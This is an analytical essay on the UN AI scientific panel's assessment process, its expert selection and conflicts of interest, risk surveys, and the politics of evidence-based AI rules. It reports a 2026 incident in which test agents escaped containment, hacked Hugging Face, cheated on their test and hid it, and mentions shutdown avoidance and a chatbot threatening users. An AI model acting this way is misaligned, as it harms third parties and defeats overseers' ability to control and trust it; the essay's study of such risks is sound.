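### The Hugging Face incident and the 67-day brief

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their restricted environment during a test of their hacking skills, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the period investigators examined, and some concealed attempts to cheat on the test, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

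Masaracchia writes on the website DataEthics that Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible. On 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed accounts only in late August, and the UN Panel published its brief less than four weeks later. The Panel therefore had no detailed public account to assess for about the first 40 of the 67 days.

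The brief cites the investigation by METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days, according to the summary reposted by Pacifici (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI could redact what they published, though METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. This is much better than relying on the company's word, but 40 experts from every region still depended for important facts on three people whom OpenAI had let in, and no other group could easily repeat the work.

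The immediate lesson, according to the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), was that OpenAI's tests lacked basic cybersecurity. The Panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Better cybersecurity would help now, but it might stop working once agents can understand the safeguards and plan around them.

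The argument depends on a distinction between incompetence and misalignment. An AI system that gives wrong answers out of ignorance will usually improve as it becomes more capable. A misaligned system consistently acts toward a goal its user does not want, and better planning can make the problem worse by helping it pursue that goal more effectively. The Panel classed the OpenAI agents as misaligned. According to the brief, as quoted by Common Dreams, they cheated on the test and went to great lengths to hide it, although nobody had assigned them that goal.

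The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat its uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable. Some experts find outcomes such as human extinction plausible, while others think them highly unlikely. The Panel found no reliable estimate of the odds.

### The reviewers came afterwards

On 6 October, 15 days after the brief appeared, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel had presented a company's failure as a technical mystery. In their view, the system "did exactly what it was built to do", because agents will take harmful shortcuts if a company gives them a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few norms. They want more emphasis on making companies legally liable. The brief also discusses liability, but says that applying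 it to advanced AI raises hard questions about who caused a loss and what counts as reasonable care.

This objection is partly unfair, since the Panel named poor cybersecurity as the immediate lesson and wrote that the agents' behavior followed from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The two accounts are also compatible, because the agents were misaligned by the Panel's definition even if OpenAI's choices fully explain why.

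We can't tell from one incident at a company with poor security whether agents trained in the same way would behave well at a company with good security. If they did, ordinary safety engineering and liability law might be enough. If they kept looking for ways out, governments would also need better methods of training and control.

Tucker and colleagues have a stronger objection to the Panel's language. The Panel said it used words like "cheat" and "try" only as shorthand, but it then wrote that some agents, for the benefit of the group, "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward. We can establish that an agent broke into a server or deleted evidence without knowing its motives, but a claim about willing sacrifice depends much more on how we interpret the text agents produce. Tucker and colleagues think that text shows only what output was plausible given the training data and the context.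 They may be too dismissive, because the text often helps predict what an agent does next. Still, the Panel could have described the behavior without the word "willingly".

An outside reviewer would probably have caught this before publication. IPCC authors have to answer reviewers' comments in writing, while the UN Panel got this criticism from a magazine two weeks after publication. The Panel can still respond, because it issued the brief as an "advance unedited version", the UN's label for a text its editors haven't finished with. Guterres also encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage further, dpa-AFX reported. Review after publication can work if the authors revise the text, although journalists and diplomats will mostly remember the first version.

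### What else the speed costs

The preliminary report is brief, covering its seven domains in about 18 pages, with roughly one page on the economy. It cites about 400 works, whereas the IPCC's sixth assessment covered tens of thousands. The UN Panel says that it did not try to cover every risk and opportunity, and that any snapshot of the field "requires a commitment to revision".

The UN Panel's experts also saved time by drawing on earlier work. They cite the International AI Safety Report for the finding that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. This is normal in a review of existing research, but Bengio leads both bodies, so governments should not treat agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation.

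The report represents a "broad consensus", and the Panel does not expect any member to endorse every point. This lets 40 people finish in four months, but readers can't find out whether one member or ten objected to a given sentence.

A fast assessment can still include outside review. Groups as varied as the Royal Society, Mozilla, OpenAI and Hugging Face have commented on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, and a new edition still came out in a year. A full round of comments is probably impractical only at the pace of the thematic brief, and even there, two weeks of comments from a dozen critics would have delayed publication only slightly.

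The largest sacrifice is government approval. The UN Panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", which protects them from political editing but leaves every government free to ignore them. Delegates also had only five days to read the preliminary report before the Geneva meeting. Twenty-two countries adopted a declaration on human control of AI on the day the brief came out, so they had probably settled the text without the brief.

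### Two reports, or a vote

Writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, Pouget and colleagues proposed two coordinated reports, a fast one and a slow one with governments closely involved. The International AI Safety Report shows that the fast one is feasible. Nobody is producing the slow one, because the UN Panel is also fast and independent.

A slow report would be useless for tracking what the latest models can do, but it might still be worth having on jobs, environmental impact and which regulations work, where evidence builds up over years and governments have to accept the conclusions. It could also settle definitions, such as what counts as a serious AI incident. A government that had approved a definition in a UN report would find it harder to dispute that definition in a treaty. Someone would have to reconcile the two reports, though, because the current bodies published different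 starting figures for the same mathematics test despite sharing a leader.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a smaller change, that the UN Panel decide by supermajority vote instead of consensus. A simple calculation shows why this could save time. Suppose that each member independently accepts a draft sentence with a probability of 98%. The chance that all 40 accept it is

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45%

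so more than half of such sentences would need rewriting. If two-thirds of the members were enough, a sentence would need 27 votes and would almost certainly pass. With 195 governments and the same 98%, the chance of unanimity falls to about 2%.

This exaggerates the problem, because people in a room persuade each other rather than deciding independently. Even so, a text that nearly everyone accepts can take a long time to finish if a single objection can reopen it.

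The UN Panel already avoids much of this difficulty by working through broad consensus, so formal voting would probably not make it much faster. Voting would, however, let the Panel publish the count, so governments could distinguish a finding about loss of control that passed by 38 votes to 2 from one that passed by 27 to 13. But members from one region might repeatedly lose, and their governments could then reject the whole report. Publishing the dissenters' reasons next to the count would help, since readers could then judge whether the objection was scientific.

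### Can one incident stand in for the whole risk?

A thematic brief can show that something is possible. Bengio said the July 2026 incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it "in a real system, not a laboratory". Before then, a skeptic could say that AI systems broke their safety instructions only in artificial laboratory tests. The brief could also identify which protections had failed, including network isolation, password handling, monitoring and response. This is enough to justify rules on how companies isolate their test systems, and those rules would be worth having even if Tucker and colleagues are right about everything.

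A single incident is not enough to estimate how often such incidents happen. If an event occurs once during a period of observation, the 95% confidence interval for the average number of events in a period of that length runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. The Panel says that this was not an isolated observation of misaligned goals, so it has more than one case. But to calculate a rate, researchers would also need to know how many similar tests ended without trouble, and companies don't publish this. The incidents that become public are probably not typical, since a quiet failure inside a company's network may never reach the news.

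Two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, the broad assessment's preliminary report had already warned that agents were violating their instructions in a growing number of known cases, and that interactions between agents might create new risks. It could not predict which company would have the first serious accident or which safeguard would fail. The brief supplied those details, but it had much less on how common the problem is and nothing on whether it matters more than AI's effects on employment or children.

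Aviation, which Qinghua Lu of the UN Panel recommends as a model, does both kinds of work. Under international rules, investigators should send a preliminary report within 30 days of an accident and finish the final one within a year if possible. Others collect statistics on millions of flights, which show whether flying is getting safer and which kinds of accident need the most attention. Neither replaces the other, though the statistics are based partly on the investigations.

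Crash investigators can usually secure the wreckage and flight recorders by law, but the UN Panel has no such power over AI companies. After the next incident, the Panel could have a brief ready within weeks if the company opened its records at once, but it might have little to assess if the company refused access.

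## Who counts as an expert, and who chooses which risks are assessed?

An assessment can change what governments discuss before it has any findings, because someone has already decided what it will cover, who will write it and what counts as evidence. A government might accept every finding and still think the experts answered the wrong questions. People who want rules to wait for the science should therefore say which experts they mean.

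### How an outline sets the agenda

The General Assembly made the first choices for the UN Panel when it told the members to cover the opportunities of AI as well as the risks, and to leave out military uses. The UN Panel then organised its preliminary findings into seven domains:

1. AI science, advances and trajectories
2. Applications in science, health, education and agriculture
3. Economic implications
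4. Security, systems and the environment
5. Human rights, information and democracy
6. Culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
7. Management, governance and reliability

The Panel gives loss of control no domain of its own and covers it mostly in the fourth, alongside cyberattacks, deepfakes, electronic waste and the supply of critical minerals. Biological weapons get even less space. None of the six key points on security is about them, and the Panel discusses them mainly in a short paragraph on gaps in the evidence. By contrast, it discusses how badly AI handles most of the world's languages several times, and includes a map and a separate box. Bengio and colleagues made nearly the opposite choice in 2026, giving loss of control its own section and dropping bias and environmental impacts. Delegates who read only the Panel's report would get a different idea of what most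 needs a treaty than those who read only the 2026 report.

Neither outline is neutral. The UN Panel describes machine translation that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak. An error like this could kill a patient today, while loss of control over AI could kill far more people but may never happen. To decide how many pages each risk deserves, authors have to weigh probability, severity and whose safety is at stake, and they can't do all of that from the research literature alone.

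The choice of authors matters too, since experts know their own field best. Much of what the Panel reports about languages comes from a 2026 study that one of its members, Anna Korhonen, co-wrote. The Panel's explanation of why language models write fluently but not always truthfully comes from an article that another member, Bernhard Schölkopf, co-wrote. This is normal, because the UN picks experts for their published work, and IPCC authors also cite themselves. But a different group of 40 experts would have drawn on different papers and probably raised different concerns.

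The standard of evidence also favors some risks over others, because a review of existing research can include little about a risk that nobody has funded research on. The Panel notes that economic studies of AI concentrate on rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, and warns that policies based on them may not suit the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live. A stricter standard would not solve this. If the Panel had accepted only peer-reviewed studies of harm outside the laboratory, it could have written very little about loss of control.

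### How the UN picked 40 people

The UN says it received over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries after advertising for candidates in the autumn of 2025. It wanted outstanding expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and of men and women. Its *Open Call for Candidates* also set a limit of two people per nationality or affiliation and excluded UN staff. Guterres said three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. He then recommended 19 women and 21 men, or about one applicant in 65.

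The General Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so a government could not oppose one person without opposing all 40. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

This table counts the members by the country next to their names in the preliminary report:

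| UN regional group | Panel members | Countries in the group |
|---|---|---|
| African | 8 | 54 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 54 |
| Eastern European | 3 | 23 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 4 | 33 |
| Western European and others (including the United States) | 15 | 29 |

The Western group has 15% of the countries and 38% of the Panel's seats, which is too many if seats should be proportional to the number of countries or people. If seats should instead reflect where companies and universities build advanced AI, the United States has very few, since American institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable models of 2025 and only two members are American.

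Nationality is also a poor guide to where someone works. Hoda Heidari, whom the Panel lists under Iran, teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, teaches at Princeton. A rule about nationality therefore does not limit how many members depend on American employers, though members like these may well bring knowledge of other countries that their American colleagues lack.

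The members of the United Nations panel come from universities, companies, civil society, government and the technical community, according to the UN's *Panel Members*. Computer scientists are the largest group, but the panel also includes Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher, and Sonia Livingstone, who studies how children use media. The International AI Safety Report has more contributors from organisations that specialise in the risks of advanced AI, such as Apollo Research and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, than the panel does. This is probably both a cause and an effect of the report's narrower scope.

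### Company ties and private declarations

During the negotiations, governments widely agreed that the UN Panel needed protection from big technology companies. Yet Oweke counts four of the 40 members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, and notes that critics have accused some of these companies of suppressing unfavorable research by their employees. His count covers only current American employers, so it excludes Jian Wang. Wang, one of the two Chinese members, founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a research laboratory, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026).

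Experts can also have interests that aren't commercial. Yoshua Bengio co-leads LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI, and its work seems more urgent if current AI is dangerous. This doesn't make him wrong, and anyone who has spent years on a question will have some stake in the answer.

The European Union (2025) took a stricter approach, saying that experts on the scientific panel that helps enforce its AI Act should be independent of any provider of AI systems or models. But the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued in *ICCL's The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that AI companies have spent years setting up think tanks and capturing academia, so the European Commission could not manage the conflicts of interest that remain.

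Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025 and employ many of the people who know how those models work, so excluding everyone with company ties would deprive the assessment of their expertise. The UN could instead let company employees explain the technology but keep them from drafting findings about their employers.

UN Panel members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. The UN's description of this rule does not mention publishing the disclosures. According to Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' disclosure forms in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee review them in confidence. The article also describes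 it as awkward that the UN Panel, which is concerned about concentrated power, gets its money from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which was built on technology wealth.

According to UNRIC, Ukraine's representative expressed "serious reservations" about one appointee, whom Russia had nominated, citing the expert's close links with Russian institutions, which included managing a leading state-owned bank.

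A passage in the preliminary report shows why public declarations would help. As an example of AI that suits local conditions, the UN Panel cites a health assistant with 93% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for a foreign rival. Its source is a trade magazine article about a product of SberHealth, part of the group around Sberbank, Russia's largest state-owned bank. A reader who knows about Ukraine's objection will wonder whether the Russian member proposed the passage and whether the figure is right. The citation doesn't show that the member proposed it or that the figure is wrong, but the source and the disclosure rule offer little reassurance. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report even if the panel that wrote it was fully competent.

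### Credible, relevant and legitimate

*Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (Cash et al., 2003) sets out the best-known tests for scientific advice, drawing on cases from environmental and development policy. Advice is credible if its evidence and arguments are scientifically adequate. It is relevant (the paper's term is "salient") if it helps with decisions people face. It is legitimate if those affected think the process was unbiased and treated their values and interests fairly. Advice tends to fail if it lacks any one of these qualities, and efforts to improve one often weaken another.

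The UN Panel has already faced several of these trade-offs. Government approval would make its reports more legitimate but perhaps less credible. Its short briefs on current events are relevant because they appear quickly, but Oweke points out that they get less scientific scrutiny. Company employees know things about the newest systems that nobody else does, but many readers will trust a report less if those employees helped write it.

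Regional balance can improve both legitimacy and credibility. It is usually a matter of legitimacy, and it can reduce credibility if the selectors pass over a leading specialist to fill a seat. But an expert who can read Tigrinya is more likely to notice the insecticide error than a more famous one who can't.

In a June 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke described the relationship between credibility and legitimacy as "a fragile equilibrium". Too much government involvement damages credibility, while complete isolation can make findings irrelevant to policymakers. Developing countries had wanted more say in nominating experts, but settled for a process that required the Secretary-General only to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations.

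Governments also wanted to limit the UN's own involvement. According to Oweke, UN agencies compete for donors' money and responsibility over AI, and sometimes lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates. Governments therefore did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat. The Office coordinates it anyway, with staff from ITU and UNESCO, so the three bodies that reviewed the candidates now support those chosen. The secretariat does not direct the scientific work, but the Panel described a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for talks between governments and AI companies, a recommendation its hosts would presumably like.

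On the day of the appointments, the United Kingdom asked members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and then to publish these procedures. This was a sensible request, as it would make the Panel more legitimate with almost no loss of credibility.

### Are the Panel's questions political?

The UN Panel describes its mandate as scientific and non-political. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) replies that questions about how countries should build AI capacity, attract investment and govern AI are "fundamentally political". In his view, the UN assumes that AI will and should spread everywhere, and asks only how more countries can take part. A country might build its own data centers and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models.

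He is right that evidence alone cannot determine what counts as an opportunity, but this doesn't make the findings political. The American share of the world's AI computing power is the same whether a reader considers it a danger or an achievement. Fudan University's commentary is much more favorable. It praises the Panel for moving the debate from competing opinions towards shared evidence and for treating developing countries as more than recipients of technology.

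McNeil also criticizes the Panel for failing to recommend reforms that would redistribute control over AI. The Panel isn't allowed to recommend policies, so this is an objection to its mandate.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, would probably doubt that anyone can completely separate the science from the politics. For *The Fifth Branch* (1990), she examined the scientific committees that advise American regulators. Their members constantly had to make judgments that were partly about policy, such as how much evidence of harm was enough, and they negotiated with officials over where the science ended. In a 2003 article, *Technologies of Humility*, she asked experts to be open about how they frame a problem, who is vulnerable, who gains and loses, and how people will learn from mistakes. The UN Panel does fairly well on vulnerability because it considers children, women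 and poorer countries, but it explains much less about how it chose its seven domains.

Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, gives more practical advice in *The Honest Broker* (2007). If a tornado is approaching, everyone in the building wants to survive, so information about its path more or less settles what to do. Scientific information would not settle a dispute about abortion in the same way. When values conflict, Pielke thinks experts can answer specific factual questions or set out a range of options, but should not promote one policy as if it were the neutral result of science.

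The preliminary report only partly meets this standard. Its table on ways to release AI models is good because it shows what outsiders gain and what developers lose when a model is more open, without choosing for the reader. But the Panel also says that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating how systems work, which may be correct but is a policy recommendation.

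### Do states and companies define the danger?

In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, a *China Daily* essay republished by Tsinghua's CISS, Dong Ting (2025) goes further than McNeil and argues that people first construct a story about risk and then look for technical threats to fit it. In Dong's account, the United States stresses existential risks from the most advanced models, which makes American companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe talks about ethics and trustworthy AI, where it can build on its experience with data protection. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Companies promote the safety benchmarks on which they do well, and each profession warns about the problems it knows how to study.

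This explains quite a lot about who emphasizes which risks, but it fits the American government poorly. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. More importantly, a government's motive for stressing a risk doesn't tell us whether the risk is real. Dong accepts this, and says that solid technical research and safeguards remain essential however people define the risks.

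She concludes that a single framework for AI risk is neither achievable nor necessary, and that countries should try different models of governance and learn from each other. This is reasonable for risks that stay mostly within one country, such as discrimination in hiring. It is much less reasonable for an engineered pandemic, because a country with good rules would still suffer if another country's rules failed.

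The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* objects to any authoritative panel. The institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, wrote the piece shortly after the Bletchley summit. The piece repeats criticisms that the IPCC is too pessimistic, that scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments can fill author teams with people who share their ideology. It also warns that an AI panel might end up approving models before companies could sell them.

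The UN Panel has no power to approve anything. The charge of pessimism is also hard to assess, since other critics say the IPCC is too optimistic. The worry about conformity is more serious, because the preliminary report does not show how many members objected to any finding. The Panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreements, and it could start by documenting those among its own members.

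### Evidence that only companies have

Even an ideal group of experts would depend on companies for much of its evidence about frontier systems. The UN Panel's account of how good AI has become at hacking relies heavily on publications by Anthropic about its own Mythos model. The Panel reports that AI developers use AI to write 75% of their new code, but its source for this is a blog post by Google's chief executive. Several companies hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them.

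Outsiders can check some claims about AI models. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, after it began using advanced AI models to find them. That is good evidence of the models' ability, because Mozilla has its own records and did not build the models. Other checks need the developer's cooperation. For example, one method for detecting whether a model is being honest requires access to its internal activity, which companies rarely give outside evaluators.

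Companies' choices about what to publish affect which risks a panel assesses, as well as the accuracy of its findings. A company that publishes a study of its model's hacking skills warns the public but also advertises the model. It has less reason to publish a study of users who became dependent on its chatbot. A panel that reviews whatever is available will therefore tend to know more about hacking than about dependence, and governments may mistake the amount of evidence for the size of the risk.

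### What can a panel claim when experts disagree?

Surveys of experts show how much the answers depend on who is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with excellent records on short-term questions) debated long-term risks for months. It later brought together 22 people it had chosen because they disagreed about AI, and published the results in 2024.

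| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | The same | 0.38% |
| "Concerned" group of the 22 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% |
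| "Skeptical" group of the 22 | The same | 0.12% |

In the tournament, the AI experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. It isn't clear which group deserves more trust. The experts know more about AI, but people who fear AI may be more likely to study its risks. The superforecasters have good forecasting records, but, like everyone else, they have none for human extinction.

The estimates also seem to depend on how the question is worded. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median was 5% when the question was about AI causing the outcome in general, and 10% when it was about AI causing it because humans could not control it. The second possibility is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different researchers answered the two questions, but that probably doesn't explain a doubling. About 85% of the researchers invited did not respond.

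Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, suggests that experts disagree partly because some know less than others about AI safety. In the survey, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to gain resources and avoid being shut down. This idea is central to the argument about loss of control. The experts who worried least tended to know least about such ideas. Learning about them may make people worry, or people who already worry may read more about them.

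A panel might be tempted to combine the estimates into one number, but the method of combining them matters a great deal. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Another standard method is to convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and take the geometric mean:

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.017

This gives a probability of about 1.7%. In the earlier example of a rule that costs 10 units and could prevent a loss of 1,000, the first figure means governments should wait only if waiting would make less than 9% of the loss unavoidable. The 1.7% figure raises that limit to about 58%. A panel that chose one of these methods without saying so would come close to deciding for governments when to act.

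The IPCC deals with a milder version of this problem by rating its confidence in each finding by the quality of the evidence and the level of expert agreement. It gives a numerical probability only when both are high enough. On this model, the UN Panel could state with high confidence that AI agents have broken safety instructions, because investigators have documented it. It could say with less confidence what would happen if agents became much more capable and training methods stayed the same. It should report the range of estimates for the probability of a global catastrophe and explain why they differ. It could not properly claim that science shows catastrophe is coming, or that experts have dismissed the possibility.

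The Panel could also ask its 40 members for anonymous estimates and publish all of them, along with the evidence that would change each member's mind. Officials could then see whether the members disagree about what AI systems will be able to do or about how well governments and companies would respond. Computer scientists have some special authority on the first question but not much on the second.

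## How do governments and companies use the call for more evidence?

A company that asks for more evidence before accepting a rule may want to know what the evidence shows, or it may only want the extra time, and it is likely to use the same words either way. Warnings about AI are similarly hard to interpret, because a warning can be sincere and still benefit whoever gives it.

### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the uses of doubt

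In 1964 the US Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The next year, a cancer doctor told Congress to "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence".

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) print this testimony beside a 1990 argument against climate action and a 2024 letter about AI, remove the subjects, and ask readers to guess which is which. They argue that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies followed the same "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which an industry funds biased research that casts doubt on a danger, then says there isn't enough evidence to act. S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s, helped with such a campaign and later turned against it. He called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

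Casper and colleagues object to setting the standard of proof so high that governments can't collect evidence. For example, a government that won't require safety reports until someone proves that AI is dangerous will lack the reports that might prove it.

The paper distinguishes rules about what developers may build or release from rules about how they work. Limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone the first kind, which are like bans on food ingredients. Rules of the second kind, such as a duty to document risks, produce information, much as nutrition labels do, so ignorance is a reason to adopt them. The paper lists fifteen goals of this second kind. It also warns against treating everyone who asks for evidence as a single camp, because they often disagree with each other.

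### Why the evidence on AI is skewed

Casper and colleagues say that existing evidence is also a biased sample, partly because companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them.

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows what such choices can do. Suppose that 20% of a company's safety tests reveal a serious problem, and that it publishes 90% of the reassuring results but only 30% of the worrying ones. The share of published results that show a problem is then

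(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 8%

If the company ran ten times as many tests, the published share would still be about 8%, and readers would be more confident in the wrong number. More evidence helps only if outsiders can see the unpublished results too.

Companies may never put some of the evidence in writing. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about employees who report design faults by email, because an opposing lawyer could use the email in court. A company that follows this advice creates fewer damaging records, but it also knows less about its own product.

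Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily spot a chatbot that openly insults an ethnic group, and developers can train it to stop. Subtler prejudice in the words it associates with that group often remains after the training and is harder to detect. Many tests meant to measure safety mostly reflect a model's general ability, so their results can mislead.

Harms without precedent are easy to dismiss because nothing has gone wrong yet. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record made it easier for engineers to neglect warnings. But a shuttle that fails on one flight in ten would still complete nine flights safely about 39% of the time (0.9⁹), so nine successes are weak evidence against even a very high failure rate.

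Researchers' backgrounds and employers also matter. Western studies of fairness tend to focus on race and gender and can miss caste, which matters a great deal in India. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of several prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. This makes it hard to find experts with no ties to the industry, though it doesn't show that the money changed anyone's findings.

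Waiting for consensus can add another bias. In June 2026 Maria Ressa, a co-chair of the UN Panel, told the General Assembly that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). She called the panel's coming report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She can't speak for every member's private views, but consensus probably didn't make the report more alarming.

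Some of these biases can exaggerate danger rather than hide it. Studies of a model's hacking skills can also serve as advertising for the model, and a researcher can more easily make a model deceive someone in a laboratory than find out how often it does so in ordinary use. So the evidence probably exaggerates some risks and understates others. Casper and colleagues give governments good reason not to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of safety, but they don't show that any particular severe risk is real.

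### Where the tobacco comparison fails

The tobacco companies disputed strong findings. The Surgeon General's committee had thousands of studies, including long-term comparisons of death rates among smokers and non-smokers. There is no comparable research on whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. People who point this out are describing the evidence accurately, unlike the tobacco industry, so the similar wording in the guessing game is little evidence of anyone's motives.

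Climate science in 1990 is a better comparison. Fred Singer, who wrote the climate passage, called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In the same year, the IPCC reported that the warming so far could be natural. Singer was right that important questions were open, but that alone didn't mean governments should wait, because the decision also depended on how much harm a delay could cause.

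Another difference is that AI companies can prevent much of the research on their systems by not cooperating, which makes AI a harder case than tobacco. Epidemiologists could study smokers without help from cigarette companies, so those companies had to attack the research after it was published.

Nobody should want some kinds of evidence, either. In 2024 Transformer conceded that AI had not yet helped amateurs design biological weapons or carry out catastrophic cyberattacks, but noted that ideally the world will never have evidence of such catastrophes. A government that insists on seeing mass casualties before it regulates will act too late. It could instead ask for tests of whether a model could give a novice useful help with such attacks, which researchers can at least try to provide.

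### SB 1047 and what California did next

California had this argument in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

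Zoe Lofgren and several other members of Congress from California urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject SB 1047, the state's AI safety bill. Their letter, as Casper and colleagues report, said there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties and warned of unintended effects on American competitiveness.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". But he also said that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". One of his main objections was that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. That objection is about what a rule should target, and it could be right even if the risks are severe.

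Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. In September 2025, a year after the veto, he signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and protects employees who raise concerns. California has also passed narrower laws, including one on companion chatbots.

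SB 53 kept much of the reporting in SB 1047 but dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits. California thus postponed limits on what companies may release but adopted rules that produce information, which is close to the distinction that Casper and colleagues recommend. It is unclear whether the expert report persuaded Newsom or he simply preferred a lighter law. Either way, the reporting duties arrived about a year later than they would have under SB 1047.

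The episode also complicates one of Casper and colleagues' accusations. They complain that when Bommasani and 16 co-authors called for evidence-based AI policy in 2024, five of the seventeen did not disclose ties to companies. One of the five, Fei-Fei Li, went on to co-lead Newsom's expert group. She should have disclosed her company, but the group helped to produce a law, which counts against the idea that the call for evidence was a delaying tactic.

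### Alarm can serve interests too

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an old alliance between Baptists and bootleggers. Both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the laws removed their legal competition. Critics of AI regulation allege a similar alliance, with researchers who fear AI as the Baptists and the leading AI companies as the bootleggers.

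Fixed compliance costs do burden small companies more than large ones. A reporting duty that costs $2 million a year takes 0.01% of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% from a start-up that earns $10 million. SB 1047 and SB 53 address this problem by applying their main duties only to very expensive models or very large companies.

Hiscott describes a more cynical possibility, that company leaders stress or exaggerate the dangers of AI so that regulators will rely on their guidance and the industry can control its own oversight.

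Companies' behavior fits this theory only partly. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. If the leading companies had all seen the bill as protection from competitors, they would presumably have supported it. But a company can favor regulation in general and still oppose each bill that would bind it, which would give it a reputation for responsibility while accepting few obligations.

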